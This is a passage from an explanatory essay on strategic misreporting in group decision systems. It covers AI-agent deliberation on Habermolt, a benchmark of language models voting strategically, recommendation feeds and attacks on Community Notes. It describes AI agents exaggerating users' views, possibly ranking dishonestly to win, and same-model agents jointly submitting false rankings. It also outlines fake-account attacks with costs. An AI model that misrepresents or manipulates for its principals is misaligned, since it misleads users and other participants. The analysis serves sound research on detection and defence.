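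Researchers could run a first test without new participants, because the developers have published their questions and the data they collected from people, and say that ordinary chatbots could perform the machine's two roles. Researchers could rewrite one opinion in each group to make it more extreme, run the procedure again and check whether the winning statement moves towards that person's original opinion. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes a similar check for live deliberations, which regenerates a statement without one person's contribution to estimate how much it mattered. This could identify a member with unusual influence, but not whether she meant what she wrote.

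### Delegating the discussion to agents

The Habermas Machine still needs people to write opinions, rank drafts and return with critiques. Habermolt, a public website, lets an AI agent do all this for each user (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026, *HABERMOLT*). The agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It then regularly checks for new deliberations and joins any for which it judges its notes sufficient, even if the user doesn't know the deliberation exists.

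In each deliberation on Habermolt, the agent writes an opinion on the user's behalf and ranks the candidate statements. It can also add its own statement if an important position seems to be missing. The site uses the Schulze rule to pick the winner from the agents' rankings, and updates the result whenever someone joins or changes something. By May 2026, Habermolt had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

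The site places a newly added statement in the middle of each earlier agent's ranking until that agent ranks it. This weakens the protection against copies, because a copy of a statement that everyone ranks last starts in the middle of their lists, well above the original. The records contain only one ranking per agent in each deliberation, which suggests that agents seldom go back to update their rankings.

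#### Does writing to win distort the statements?

Low and colleagues worried that an agent would write statements to beat the others instead of expressing what its user believes. To test this, they compared Habermolt's method with nine alternatives, using opinions from ten deliberations. In some of the alternatives, the agents only ranked statements supplied to them.

Two language models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as judges. To assess representativeness, they decided whether the method's statement fitted each agent's notes and opinion better than a statement that a single model wrote in one step. They also rated how specific and ready to implement each statement was, from 1 to 5. The table lists the GPT judge's result first and the Claude judge's second.

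| Method | Preferred to the single-step statement | Readiness to implement |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank, Schulze rule | 62%, 93% | 2.2, 1.5 |
| Same rankings, Bradley–Terry model | 57%, 88% | 2.3, 1.6 |
| One model writes a single statement | 50%, 50% (by definition) | 1.8, 1.4 |
| One model writes a single, very specific statement | 26%, 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |
| One model writes 15 statements, agents rank them | 24%, 36% | 2.3, 1.8 |

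Both judges rated Habermolt's own method the most representative, and the methods that separated writing from ranking did much worse. These measures therefore did not support the worry about writing to win. The choice of voting rule also mattered little, since the Bradley–Terry model gave similar results from the same rankings. However, the judges disagreed sharply about the very specific statement, so the scores depend heavily on which model is the judge.

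The measures would miss most kinds of manipulation. The judges compared each statement with the agent's notes and opinion, so if an agent had exaggerated its user's opinion, they would have treated the exaggeration as what the user wanted. Averaging over agents also hides cases in which one user gains and another loses. The agents that Habermolt hosts were instructed to look for common ground when writing statements and to follow their users' values when ranking them, so their good results are weak evidence about how agents instructed to win would perform.

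The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of who writes the statements, because Habermolt's agents had added and ranked statements over several weeks, while the alternatives produced theirs in a single round.

#### Exaggeration that nobody asked for

Users can correct anything their agent writes, and a weekly email shows them an action by the agent that may misrepresent them. But of the 91 users whose hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had revised one.

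When users corrected what their agents had written, they often toned it down. One changed a description of AI as "essential" infrastructure to "supporting" infrastructure, and another replaced "always" with "generally". These few corrections come from only 12 exchanges between users and their agents, about half of them prompted by a special email. The agents' wording may have been too strong because Habermolt instructs them to open with a clear claim, avoid hedging and present only one side. Such instructions make an honest user look more extreme than she is. In a system that writes statements from opinions, they could have much the same effect as deliberate exaggeration.

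Agents can also replace their users' views with a language model's typical output. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with "Technical safety governance is". Opinions were more varied when the agent had first interviewed its user on the topic, though the site had only 33 such opinions. If users rarely check what their agents write, neither kind of error is likely to be corrected.

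### Can language models vote strategically?

Few people would work out how to manipulate the Schulze rule over a parking charge. An AI agent could do it for them with almost no effort, so delegation may make manipulation much more common.

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can vote strategically, using a benchmark of 600 small elections with five voters and three to five options. The model plays one voter. It receives its own true ranking, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the order for breaking ties, and then submits a ballot. A program has already tried every possible ballot, which shows whether the model's choice improved the result and whether a better one existed. In half the elections no lie can help, which tests whether a model lies when it has no reason to.

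The benchmark also varies the instructions. One version tells the model to vote sincerely, another tells it to get the best winner it can, a third reminds it that honest voting matters, and a fourth tells it to act as an expert on voting. The full plan calls for 9,600 responses from four models.

So far the researchers have published only the benchmark's design and some baselines, with no results from language models. A voter who picks a ballot at random improves the outcome in 22% of the elections where a lie can help. This falls to 13% under the Borda count and rises to 30% under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places. A perfect manipulator gets an outcome that is, on average, 1.26 places higher in its true ranking. The benchmark includes Copeland's rule but not the Schulze rule, which also relies on majority votes between pairs of options.

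This benchmark measures only part of what matters for delegates. Five options have only 120 possible rankings, so an agent that can run code can try them all, however badly it reasons about voting. Computational hardness therefore offers no protection at this size. In practice, it is harder to predict what other people will report. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite work by Wesley Holliday and others, who trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to manipulate elections with limited information. The Borda count was comparatively easy for the networks to manipulate, while instant-runoff voting was difficult.

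Habermolt makes it easier to predict how other agents will rank statements, because agents can read all the opinions in a deliberation before they contribute and the site displays how agents have ranked each statement. Users can also connect agents they run themselves, with any model and any instructions. Such an agent could test different rankings against the existing ones. It could also draft several statements, estimate how the other agents would rank each one and submit the draft most likely to win. Hiding opinions and rankings until everyone had submitted theirs would make this harder, but Habermolt lets people join at any time and has no automatic closing date.

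Delegation could also make it easier for groups to manipulate the vote. The four people who wanted statement B had to agree to bury A, and three of them could only have produced a tie. Agents built on the same model with the same instructions might all submit the same false ranking without communicating. If a popular agent voted strategically by default, its users could together change results without knowing it.

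## Personal recommendation feeds

TikTok, Spotify and similar services choose videos or songs for each user separately. They usually infer users' preferences from what they watch, skip and like rather than asking them, so almost anything a user does can affect what she sees next. Many users know this, and some change their behaviour to steer the feed.

Suppose a music service plays someone ten songs. The first is a ballad, which she would enjoy. If she listens to it, the service plays nine more ballads, and she soon tires of them. If she skips it, the service plays nine rock songs, which she likes fairly well.

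| What happens | Value of first song | Value of other nine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She listens, and the service plays more ballads | 1 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| She skips, and the service plays rock | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| She listens, and the service plays rock anyway | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

A naive user listens to a ballad she likes because that is best for her at the moment, but a forward-looking user skips it because she considers the whole session and how she thinks the service will react.

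A researcher can tell naive users from forward-looking ones without knowing their tastes. Only a forward-looking user's behaviour can depend on what she believes about the algorithm or on whether she expects more recommendations.

### The music player experiment

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested these predictions with what seems to be the first experiment of its kind. They built a music player and recruited 750 people online to use it. They analyzed data from 657 of them, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each person had two five-minute sessions in which they could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player chose every song at random, so people's actions did not affect which songs it picked.

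The researchers varied only what they told participants. At the start, they told some to expect personal recommendations at the end, and others that the study was about the general population's taste. Before the second session, they told some that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. A third group got no such information.

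People who thought likes and dislikes mattered more than listening time used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who thought listening time mattered more. People who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't, and skipped 3 more songs within the first five seconds.

Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. This is a less convincing explanation for the effect of expecting recommendations, because that expectation also led people to use controls that the instructions hadn't mentioned. But if people were using what they knew about the algorithm to get better recommendations, that knowledge should have had a larger effect on the behavior of those who expected recommendations, and the researchers found no significant difference. They suggest that people rely on habits from other services, where they assume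 that likes count most.

The experiment also can't show how often people misreported, because the researchers didn't know which songs each person really liked. Someone who presses "like" more often on songs she enjoys is only making her tastes clearer. The evidence of misreporting comes from a follow-up survey. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but pressed "like" on it anyway to get more punk music. Others avoided pressing "like" on songs they enjoyed because they didn't want a feed full of similar ones.

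About 47% of answers described strategic behaviour on real services, 28% did not, and the rest were unclear. The 47% is rough because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers ten times, and the share varied with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) reports another survey, of 100 TikTok users, in which about 60% tried to influence their future feed, including people who simply made sure to watch what they wanted more of.

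Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) later tested whether steering a feed works. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, they created TikTok accounts with identical viewing histories and had them respond differently to cooking videos. These videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and under 5% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". But users have to open a menu or press and hold a video to find that option.

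When accounts that had been skipping cooking videos started watching them again, the videos returned to their feeds in all five runs of the experiment. The feed should do this for a user who has changed her mind, but for a user trying to break a habit it is a relapse, and viewing alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

### Poor inference and conflicting wishes

The impossibility theorems pose no problem for a feed that serves one person, because the feed can give her what she wants most. This rule is strategy-proof and efficient. It is also dictatorial, but that is harmless when the outcome affects nobody else.

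The listener skips the ballad only because the service wrongly treats her interest in one ballad as a request for nine more. If it inferred her preferences correctly, she could listen to the ballad and then get rock, as in the last row of the table. A button for playing a song without affecting later recommendations would also solve the problem.

Better inference can remove the listener's reason to mislead the system, but not that of the friend who buried trip A under the Borda count. She wanted B and the other two wanted A, so she would have gained by lying even if the planner could interpret everyone's honest rankings perfectly.

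When a platform infers users' preferences poorly, misreporting can even help the platform. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) gives the example of a user who enjoys a few comedies that have little in common with the other films she likes. If she stops clicking on them, the platform gets a better idea of what to recommend, and both benefit.

#### When the service wants something else

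A company may also design its feed to keep people watching, even when they would rather do something else. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who decides deliberately whether to start something but continues on impulse. For example, she wants calm music while she works, but a favourite singer distracts her and keeps her listening longer.

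Suppose that once she starts listening, she plays the singer for an average of 40 minutes and calm music for 10. If she always accepts both, the service gets more listening time by playing the singer. Calm music becomes the better choice for the service only if she accepts the singer less than a quarter of the time. She gives up some enjoyment each time she refuses, so steering the feed is worthwhile only if she cares enough about later sessions or songs. Users who don't plan far enough ahead get what the service prefers.

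Shirali shows that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click with no other benefit, can greatly reduce how far ahead users need to plan. It lets them express strong disinterest without giving up the content. The conflict is between users and the company, and a feed designed only to serve users would not have it.

### Exaggerating how one differs from others

Haupt and colleagues show that users can have reasons to mislead a feed even if its objective is identical to theirs. Their model has a trial period, in which the feed shows people a variety of content, and a later period, in which it recommends one kind. The feed assumes that behaviour in the trial reflects users' true preferences.

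The paper's main example, with specific numbers, has majority, mainstream and niche videos. Majority users like all majority videos, 90% of mainstream ones and no niche ones. Minority users like 90% of mainstream and niche videos, but no majority ones. After the trial, the feed recommends niche videos to anyone who has watched a niche video or has watched nothing. It recommends majority videos to everyone else.

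1. An honest minority user watches an average of 0.3 mainstream videos and 0.3 niche videos during the trial.
2. She has a 19% chance of watching at least one mainstream video and no niche ones. The feed then takes her for a majority user.
3. Later recommendations count twice as much as the trial, so this mistake costs her 1.8 units of enjoyment. Her expected loss is about 0.35.
4. If she skips every mainstream video, she loses only 0.3 and always gets niche recommendations. She therefore does better by skipping videos she likes.

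Another of the paper's conclusions is that minority users will watch niche videos they dislike. This doesn't follow in the example, because a user who skips everything else will get niche recommendations anyway. But watching those videos could help them get niche recommendations from a feed that requires more evidence of interest. One TikTok user in the survey described watching videos to the end because they were in the right category, even if they weren't interesting.

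Exaggeration can also hurt other members of the same group. If most minority users skip mainstream videos, the feed learns that minority users don't like them and becomes more likely to misclassify a minority user who watches one. Haupt and colleagues prove that when there are two groups, a user does at least as well when the other members of her group are honest as when they aren't.

Although the feed is designed to help everyone, uncertainty about what each user wants creates a conflict between users. When someone's history is ambiguous, a guess that helps minority users will give some majority users the wrong videos. The feed could give minority users more weight than their numbers justify, but it would then make more mistakes about the majority. Its operator could also promise that the feed will ignore views of mainstream videos. Minority users could then watch them without affecting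 their recommendations, but the feed would have less evidence about who wants what.

In this example, the feed could avoid the problem by recommending mainstream videos to everyone. Each user would like 90% of them, and nobody could gain by misreporting, because the recommendations wouldn't depend on what people did. This works only because both groups like the same compromise and the feed has that information.

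### When one user's signals change another's feed

Many services use collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the behaviour of others. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) studies a common version that looks for a few broad patterns in a table of ratings. Community Notes uses a similar method to find agreement.

Suppose six readers give a popular book 5 points and a niche book 0, while two readers do the opposite. The strength of each group's rating pattern, measured by its singular value, is 12.2 for the six readers and 7.1 for the two. If the system can learn only patterns with a strength of at least 7.5, it misses the second pattern and recommends the popular book to everyone.

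Now suppose three of the six majority readers give the niche book 4 points, although they have no interest in it. The strength of the weaker pattern rises to 7.7, so the system can learn it. The two niche readers get the book they want, and the other six still get the popular one. If all six did this, the strength would fall to 5.3, because their ratings would no longer distinguish the two books clearly enough.

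Fedorova and colleagues find conditions under which such campaigns help a minority without harming anyone else's recommendations. They also trained a language model to recommend books using data from the website Goodreads. When they simulated a campaign by 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books, the model made better recommendations to readers of the chosen niche books and lost little accuracy overall.

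People can use the same influence for less generous purposes. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) describes users who flood a service with activity to promote a favourite musician, or give false answers to change what other people see. In Fedorova and colleagues' survey of 100 users, 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds.

If every user cared only about her own feed, a system that could learn everyone's tastes could satisfy them all. But if two users disagree about what a third should see, the system can't satisfy both, however much it knows about their tastes.

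The same is true when people have to share a feed. Suppose Ann and Bob share a streaming account that shows ten recommendations. Ann wants six documentaries and Bob wants two, so the service averages the numbers they seem to want and shows four. If Ann leaves documentaries playing while she is out, she seems to want ten, and the average rises to the six she wants. Bob can then bring it down to five by never watching documentaries. They face the same problem as friends using a group trip planner. Separate profiles would solve it by giving each of them their own feed.

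### Assistants that infer values from behaviour

An AI assistant that learns its user's values from her behaviour can make the same mistakes as a feed. If it serves only her, her attempts to steer it are useful information. Haupt and colleagues connect their model to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person acts partly to teach a machine what she wants. An assistant that accounted for such teaching could recognise that someone who clicks "like" on a bad punk song may be asking for better punk songs.

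To interpret such behaviour, the assistant needs to know how its user thinks it learns. In the music experiment, a short change to the instructions greatly altered how many songs people liked or disliked, although the algorithm stayed the same. Ten likes can therefore mean different things before and after a company explains its system. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* points out that developers commonly assume people's reactions to a recommendation don't depend on the algorithm behind it.

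A company's own actions can also mislead its assistant. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign for social good. The recommender learned from how people responded to the campaign, and this made the platform more engaging even after the campaign ended.

It helps to let people use the feed without the assistant learning from what they do. When Haupt and colleagues asked TikTok users about a private mode, 28 of 100 said they would use it to watch things they avoided, explore new topics or keep certain videos from filling their feed. It also helps to ask people directly what they want more of, because they can answer without giving up anything they enjoy.

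But people may hide things for other reasons. Participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) were generally happy for a chatbot to remember information that would help with later tasks, but kept sensitive matters from it. An assistant shouldn't conclude that a user doesn't care about something just because she never mentions it.

These measures work as long as the assistant acts for one person. If it also uses what it has learned to choose a family's holiday or settle a dispute between neighbours, its user has a reason to exaggerate her preferences even if it understands her perfectly. She may search for beach hotels all winter, long before the decision, so that the assistant overestimates how much she wants to go to the coast.

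## Community Notes and the selection of fact-checks

Everyone who opens a post on X sees the same fact-check under it, whereas a personal feed can show each user something different. People who disagree about the post often disagree about the fact-check too, but a single decision applies to all of them. Community Notes bases this decision on users' ratings.

Contributors write short notes on posts they consider misleading. Other contributors rate each note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, and X shows a note publicly if its score is high enough. The system started in 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter, and Meta, TikTok and Google have since launched similar ones. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, counted 127 million ratings of 1.85 million notes up to January 2025, and found that 7.9% of the notes had Helpful status.

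### From counting votes to bridging

At first, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be Helpful. Researchers warned that coordinated groups could abuse this rule. A large group may also like a misleading note because it fits their beliefs. Twitter therefore switched to the method that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues describe in *Birdwatch* (2022). This is a form of bridging-based ranking, which rewards content that appeals to people who usually disagree.

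The method models the rating that user *u* gives to note *n*, where Helpful is 1, Somewhat Helpful is 0.5 and Not Helpful is 0:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

- μ is the general tendency to rate notes Helpful.
- *i*ᵤ is how generous this user is compared with others.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the user and the note, as positions on a single scale. Their product is positive when both are on the same side.
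- *i*ₙ is the helpfulness that remains after allowing for all this. It is the note's score, and X normally shows the note only if it reaches about 0.40.

The system estimates all the values together from the ratings, without being given users' politics. It uses matrix factorisation, choosing the values that minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values. The penalty on *i*ₙ is five times the penalty on the viewpoints, so the fit attributes support to shared viewpoint where possible.

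If the raters' values are known, scoring a note means fitting a line to a set of points, one for each rater. A point's horizontal position is the rater's viewpoint, and its height is her rating minus μ and *i*ᵤ. The slope of the line is the note's viewpoint, and its height at viewpoint 0 is the note's score. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty on the score has the same effect as giving every note about nine extra ratings of height zero. The table uses this figure and assumes typical raters, for whom μ and *i*ᵤ are both 0.17.

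| Helpful ratings | Score |
|---|---|
| 10 from viewpoint −0.5 and 10 from viewpoint +0.5 | 0.46 |
| 20 from viewpoint −0.5 | 0.24 |
| 200 from viewpoint −0.5 | 0.29 |

Only the first note passes. One camp can't publish a note just by turning up in greater numbers.

Matrix factorisation did better than the 84% rule in a survey experiment with Twitter users. People who saw notes chosen by matrix factorisation were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old rule. Republicans' helpfulness ratings rose by about ten percentage points and Democrats' by about three. But notes on divisive subjects may never win support from both sides. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, see this as a design flaw.

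### What X gave up

Showing or hiding one note is a choice between two outcomes, and a simple vote threshold is strategy-proof for such a choice. Under the 84% rule, a rater could not hurt a note by rating it Helpful or help it by rating it Not Helpful.

This guarantee covers only what people want to happen to the note, not what they think of it. A partisan who knows that a note is accurate but wants it hidden will rate it Not Helpful, which is honest in the theorems' sense because it reports her true preference. A strategy-proof vote would therefore record which side had more voters, which the designers wanted to avoid.

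Bridging also links the decisions on different notes. If contributors voted on each note separately and cared about each one independently, honesty would still be best. Under matrix factorisation, however, a rating on one note changes the estimates of the rater's viewpoint and generosity, and so her influence on other notes. For example, someone who seldom rates notes Helpful adds more to a note's score when she does.

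The 2022 version had another link of this kind. It first gave every note a provisional label, then dropped any rater who had matched fewer than 66% of the labels. If a contributor matched six out of ten, the system ignored all her ratings, including those on the notes she cared about most. It would have counted them if she had agreed with the majority on one more note. The filter considered only early ratings so that people couldn't copy published labels, but they could still guess what others would say. Together with a similar check on note writers, it removed about half of the raters.

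### When a "Not Helpful" rating raises the score

A rating can have the opposite of its intended effect even on a single note. Selvam and colleagues derive the conditions for this from the formula, and the line shows why it happens.

Suppose 19 typical raters with viewpoint −0.2 all rate a note Helpful, giving it a score just under 0.40. Then another rater, with a much more extreme viewpoint of −1, rates it too.

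| Ratings | Note's viewpoint (slope) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 19 Helpful from −0.2 | −0.39 | 0.395 |
| The same, plus Helpful from −1 | −0.36 | 0.397 |
| The same, plus Not Helpful from −1 | −0.05 | 0.412 |

Before she rates the note, the fit attributes part of its support to the viewpoint that the 19 raters share with it. This implies that she, being further out on the same side, should like the note even more. Her Not Helpful rating contradicts this, so the fitted line becomes almost flat and the fit attributes the support to the note itself. By the formula alone, the rating she gave to hide the note causes it to be published.

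This can happen only if the existing raters have similar viewpoints and the new rater's is further out in the same direction. X's full system would stop this note because it requires at least four Helpful ratings from each side.

Laprevotte identifies a more ordinary failure, in which a Helpful rating lowers the score. If 14 typical raters, spread evenly across the two sides, all rate a note Helpful, its score is 0.402. If a very generous rater in the middle, with an *i*ᵤ of 0.5, also rates it Helpful, the score falls to 0.399, because her rating counts half as much as theirs but still adds one to the number of ratings. Every strategy-proof voting rule is monotonic, which is a step in the proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, so either failure shows that this rule is not strategy-proof.

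### Fabricating agreement between camps

A larger problem is that the system estimates a rater's viewpoint from her past ratings. Someone who controls several accounts can give them different rating histories, so that they appear to belong to opposing camps, and then have them all support the same note. The formula counts this as agreement between the camps.

Selvam and colleagues, who include members of X's Community Notes team, simulated this attack on X's public data. They gave 100 invented accounts 100 ratings each, which produced account viewpoints from about −0.4 to 0.4. They also estimated how many added ratings would raise the scores of real notes less than two weeks old to the threshold. The table shows how often fewer than ten were enough.

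| Notes with a score below | Accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Accounts between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure of 10.7% is based on more extreme viewpoints than the simulated accounts reached. For the range they did reach, the figure is 7.0%. None of the notes that scored low enough to count as Not Helpful could be published this way. Similar attacks could also remove many notes that X was already showing.

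The researchers estimate that ten ratings would cost $30.50, with $30 for ten phone numbers at $3 a month each and 50 cents for labour at five cents a rating. This leaves out the work of building the accounts' histories, which would add $50 at the same rate if each account made 100 ratings, as in the simulation. An attacker could spread this cost over several notes by reusing the accounts, but that would also make them easier to detect.

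These tests covered only the matrix factorisation. X also looks for groups of accounts that rate the same notes, checks how scores change without the most active 0.1% of raters, and holds some notes back to collect more ratings. The simulation also left out ordinary contributors, who could vote down a bad note once it appeared. But the researchers did not search for the most efficient attack, so a careful attacker might need fewer ratings. They didn't try to manipulate any notes on the live site.

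Returning to a simple vote would not solve this problem. Under the old 84% rule, a note with seven Helpful ratings out of ten would have needed only nine more Helpful ratings to pass. Strategy-proofness assumes that each person votes once, so it does not protect against someone who votes ten times.

### Identity checks and random samples

Some defences make accounts harder to get. X requires a phone number from a trusted carrier and an account at least six months old. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, a contributor's ratings count only after she has submitted ten, which would barely hinder someone willing to build a history. Stricter identity checks would make attacks harder but also exclude some honest contributors. A higher threshold or tests to block automated rating would delay good notes. X could stop publishing its code and data, but then outside researchers could no longer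 check the system.

X chose a defence based on sampling. It asks some contributors to rate particular notes, and recalculates each note's score from these solicited ratings alone. If the result is too far from the ordinary score, X does not show the note. Attackers can't choose which accounts X will ask, so if X asks 1% of contributors, an attacker needs about 1,000 accounts to get ten into the sample. This raises the cost of the attack from about $30 to $3,000.

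Selvam and colleagues argue that this check neither excludes people nor slows the process, since everyone can still rate any note. It probably does both to some degree. Contributors whom X didn't ask have less power than before, because the sample can block a note they support. The check also needs enough solicited ratings to be reliable, and waiting for them takes time. In one of Laprevotte's comparisons, only 5.5% of the notes that only a proposed new rule would have published had enough ratings from sampled users to be graded.

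### Biased raters and organised campaigns

The algorithm also makes many mistakes when nobody uses fake accounts. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's open-source code on 20,000 invented notes and 10,750 simulated raters. They set each note's true helpfulness themselves, so they could count the errors. With honest raters, the algorithm usually left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those it published were unhelpful.

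The researchers then had some raters deliberately mark down helpful notes. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, without coordinating, the algorithm published no helpful notes. The filter that compares raters with the consensus stopped working because there were enough bad raters to change the consensus.

Coordinated raters who targeted only one side's notes had to make up about 20% of the population to suppress all of them, and the other side's notes still appeared as usual. If honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, coordinated raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes with as little as 5% of the population.

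X has more than a million contributors, so 5% would be over 50,000 people. A real campaign could be much smaller because it could concentrate on a few notes, whereas the simulation spread its raters across thousands. Unlike the accounts in Selvam and colleagues' attack, the simulated raters also didn't disguise their viewpoints.

There is some evidence of organised rating in practice. Columbia Journalism Review's *Get Noted* (2025) reports that the Telegram channel Shadow of Ezra asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of its own X posts as not helpful. The note had gained Helpful status about three hours after it was proposed. About a day after the appeal, it lost that status and disappeared from public view. The journalists found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and one other.

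This doesn't prove that the appeal worked. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later lose their Helpful status, but its data can't distinguish coordinated manipulation from bias or ordinary partisan disagreement. The subscribers also may not have misreported what they wanted. If they wanted the note hidden and rated it Not Helpful, a strategy-proof vote would have counted all of their ratings.

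### Giving more weight to reliable raters

The current formula adjusts for each rater's viewpoint and generosity, then gives every rater equal influence over a note's score. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, instead give more weight to raters whose past ratings followed notes' overall scores. They multiply *i*ₙ by a value for each rater, which is 1 by default and falls towards 0 if her ratings have little to do with quality. Giving more weight to the most predictable raters would not work, because strict partisans are very predictable.

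On 45 million real ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, this method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the accuracy of the current method. Simulated attacks also changed their targets' scores less. Goyal and colleagues say that the method is not fully strategy-proof. It also gives people a new reason to be strategic, since a contributor could gain influence by rating sensibly on notes she doesn't care about, then use that influence to rate dishonestly on a note she does care about.

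### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte's proposal keeps the estimates of raters' viewpoints and generosity but replaces the note's score. The aim is to publish more notes, and sooner, because X shows only about one in ten, on average 26 hours after the original post.

For each of the two sides, the rule measures the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of raters and the number of raters with viewpoints far from the centre. This gives eight measures. One note is at least as strong as another if it has no less support, no more opposition and no fewer raters of either kind on each side. The rule publishes a note if it meets four conditions:

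1. It is at least as strong as five notes that X has already published.
2. No note that X has labelled Not Helpful is at least as strong as it.
3. Its total support reaches a minimum, equal to about eight typical ratings.
4. It would still meet the first three conditions if one more person on either side opposed it as strongly as possible.

Laprevotte states the rule's guarantees as axioms and proves that the rule satisfies them. If the rule accepts one note, it must accept any note that is at least as strong. An extra supporting rating can never cause a rejection, which fixes the problem with the generous rater. Adding a published precedent can never make the rule stricter, and adding a rejected one can never make it more lenient.

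Laprevotte tested the rule on 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. The rule accepted 75.4% of the notes that X had published, and 35,945 that X had not. For notes that both published, the rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours. Of the Helpful or Not Helpful ratings that randomly sampled users gave the extra notes, 85.8% were Helpful, compared with 90.8% for all the notes X had published.

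Laprevotte suggests using the rule alongside the current system, so that a note appears if either one accepts it. An attacker would then have to defeat both to hide a note, but only one to get a note published. The simulated attacks, which used established accounts and a reconstruction of X's core algorithm, show this effect.

| Attack | Success against the core algorithm | Success with the new rule added |
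|---|---|---|
| One account hides a published note | 24.4% | 5.6% |
| Five accounts hide a published note | 66.4% | 52.5% |
| One account gets a pending note published | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| Five accounts get a pending note published | 4.0% | 17.7% |

A stricter version would also require a note to still pass with one supporting rating removed. This cuts the last figure to 11.9%, but also cuts the number of extra notes to 19,927 and the median lead to about ten minutes.

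The axioms guarantee that support never hurts a note, but they don't make the rule strategy-proof, because a Not Helpful rating can still help the note. The rating adds to the number of raters on the rater's side, and the note may have had too few of them. Someone who wants the note hidden can therefore do better by not rating it, although if she does rate it, Not Helpful is always at least as good for her as Helpful.

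Even this limited protection lasts only while the estimates of raters' viewpoints and generosity stay fixed. X would have to update them as new ratings arrived, and contributors could then again gain influence over one note by misreporting their opinions of other notes.

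## Which property to give up first

X accepted a manipulable rule for Community Notes because a simple vote, although strategy-proof, would have let the larger camp choose the fact-checks. The designer of any assistant that combines several people's values faces a similar choice. The designer could weaken any of six properties, each with different drawbacks.

| Property to give up | What the group gains | Who bears the loss | Can they see it? |
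|---|---|---|---|
| A full domain | An efficient and strategy-proof rule, such as the median | People whose preferences don't fit the assumption | Rarely, because the assistant doesn't ask about preferences it has ruled out |
| Exact strategy-proofness | Compromises that strategy-proof rules miss | Honest people and people with weaker AI agents | Rarely, because nobody sees what honest reports would have produced |
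| Efficiency | Simple rules that reward honesty, such as posted prices | Anyone who would have gained from a deal that the rule misses | Partly, because they may know there was no deal but not what they missed |
| Determinism | An equal chance for everyone, as under random dictatorship | Everyone, if the draw picks an extreme option | Yes, if the draw is public |
| Absence of payments | The option with the highest total value | People who pay, and people with little money | They see the payments, but not how far wealth decided the result |
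| Equal say | An efficient decision by one person, who has no reason to lie | Everyone else | Yes, if the group knows who decides |

The last column matters because people can object only to a loss they know about. If friends draw lots to choose a trip, the losers know that someone else's favourite won by luck. But if a planner takes the median of their budgets, they may never learn that most of them would have preferred a different figure.

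### Paying for influence

With payments, a rule can be strategy-proof and still always choose the option with the highest total value. The best-known example is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule.

1. Everyone states how much each option is worth to them in money.
2. The rule chooses the option with the highest total.
3. Each person pays the amount by which their report reduces the total value that the others get.

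Suppose Ann values option A at $10, Bob and Carol each value option B at $6, and each person values the other option at $0. B wins by $12 to $10. Without Bob, A would have won by $10 to $6, and Ann and Carol would have received $10 of value between them instead of $6. Bob therefore pays the $4 difference. Carol also pays $4, for the same reason, and Ann pays nothing because her report didn't change the result.

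Bob has no reason to lie. If the rule chooses option *x*, his gain after paying is

*v*(*x*) + *w*(*x*) − *m*

where *v*(*x*) is the option's true value to him, *w*(*x*) is its stated value to the others, and *m* is the most the others could have had without him. He can't change *m*. The rest is the total value of the option, counting his own value truthfully. If he reports honestly, the rule maximises exactly this total.

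#### The money left over

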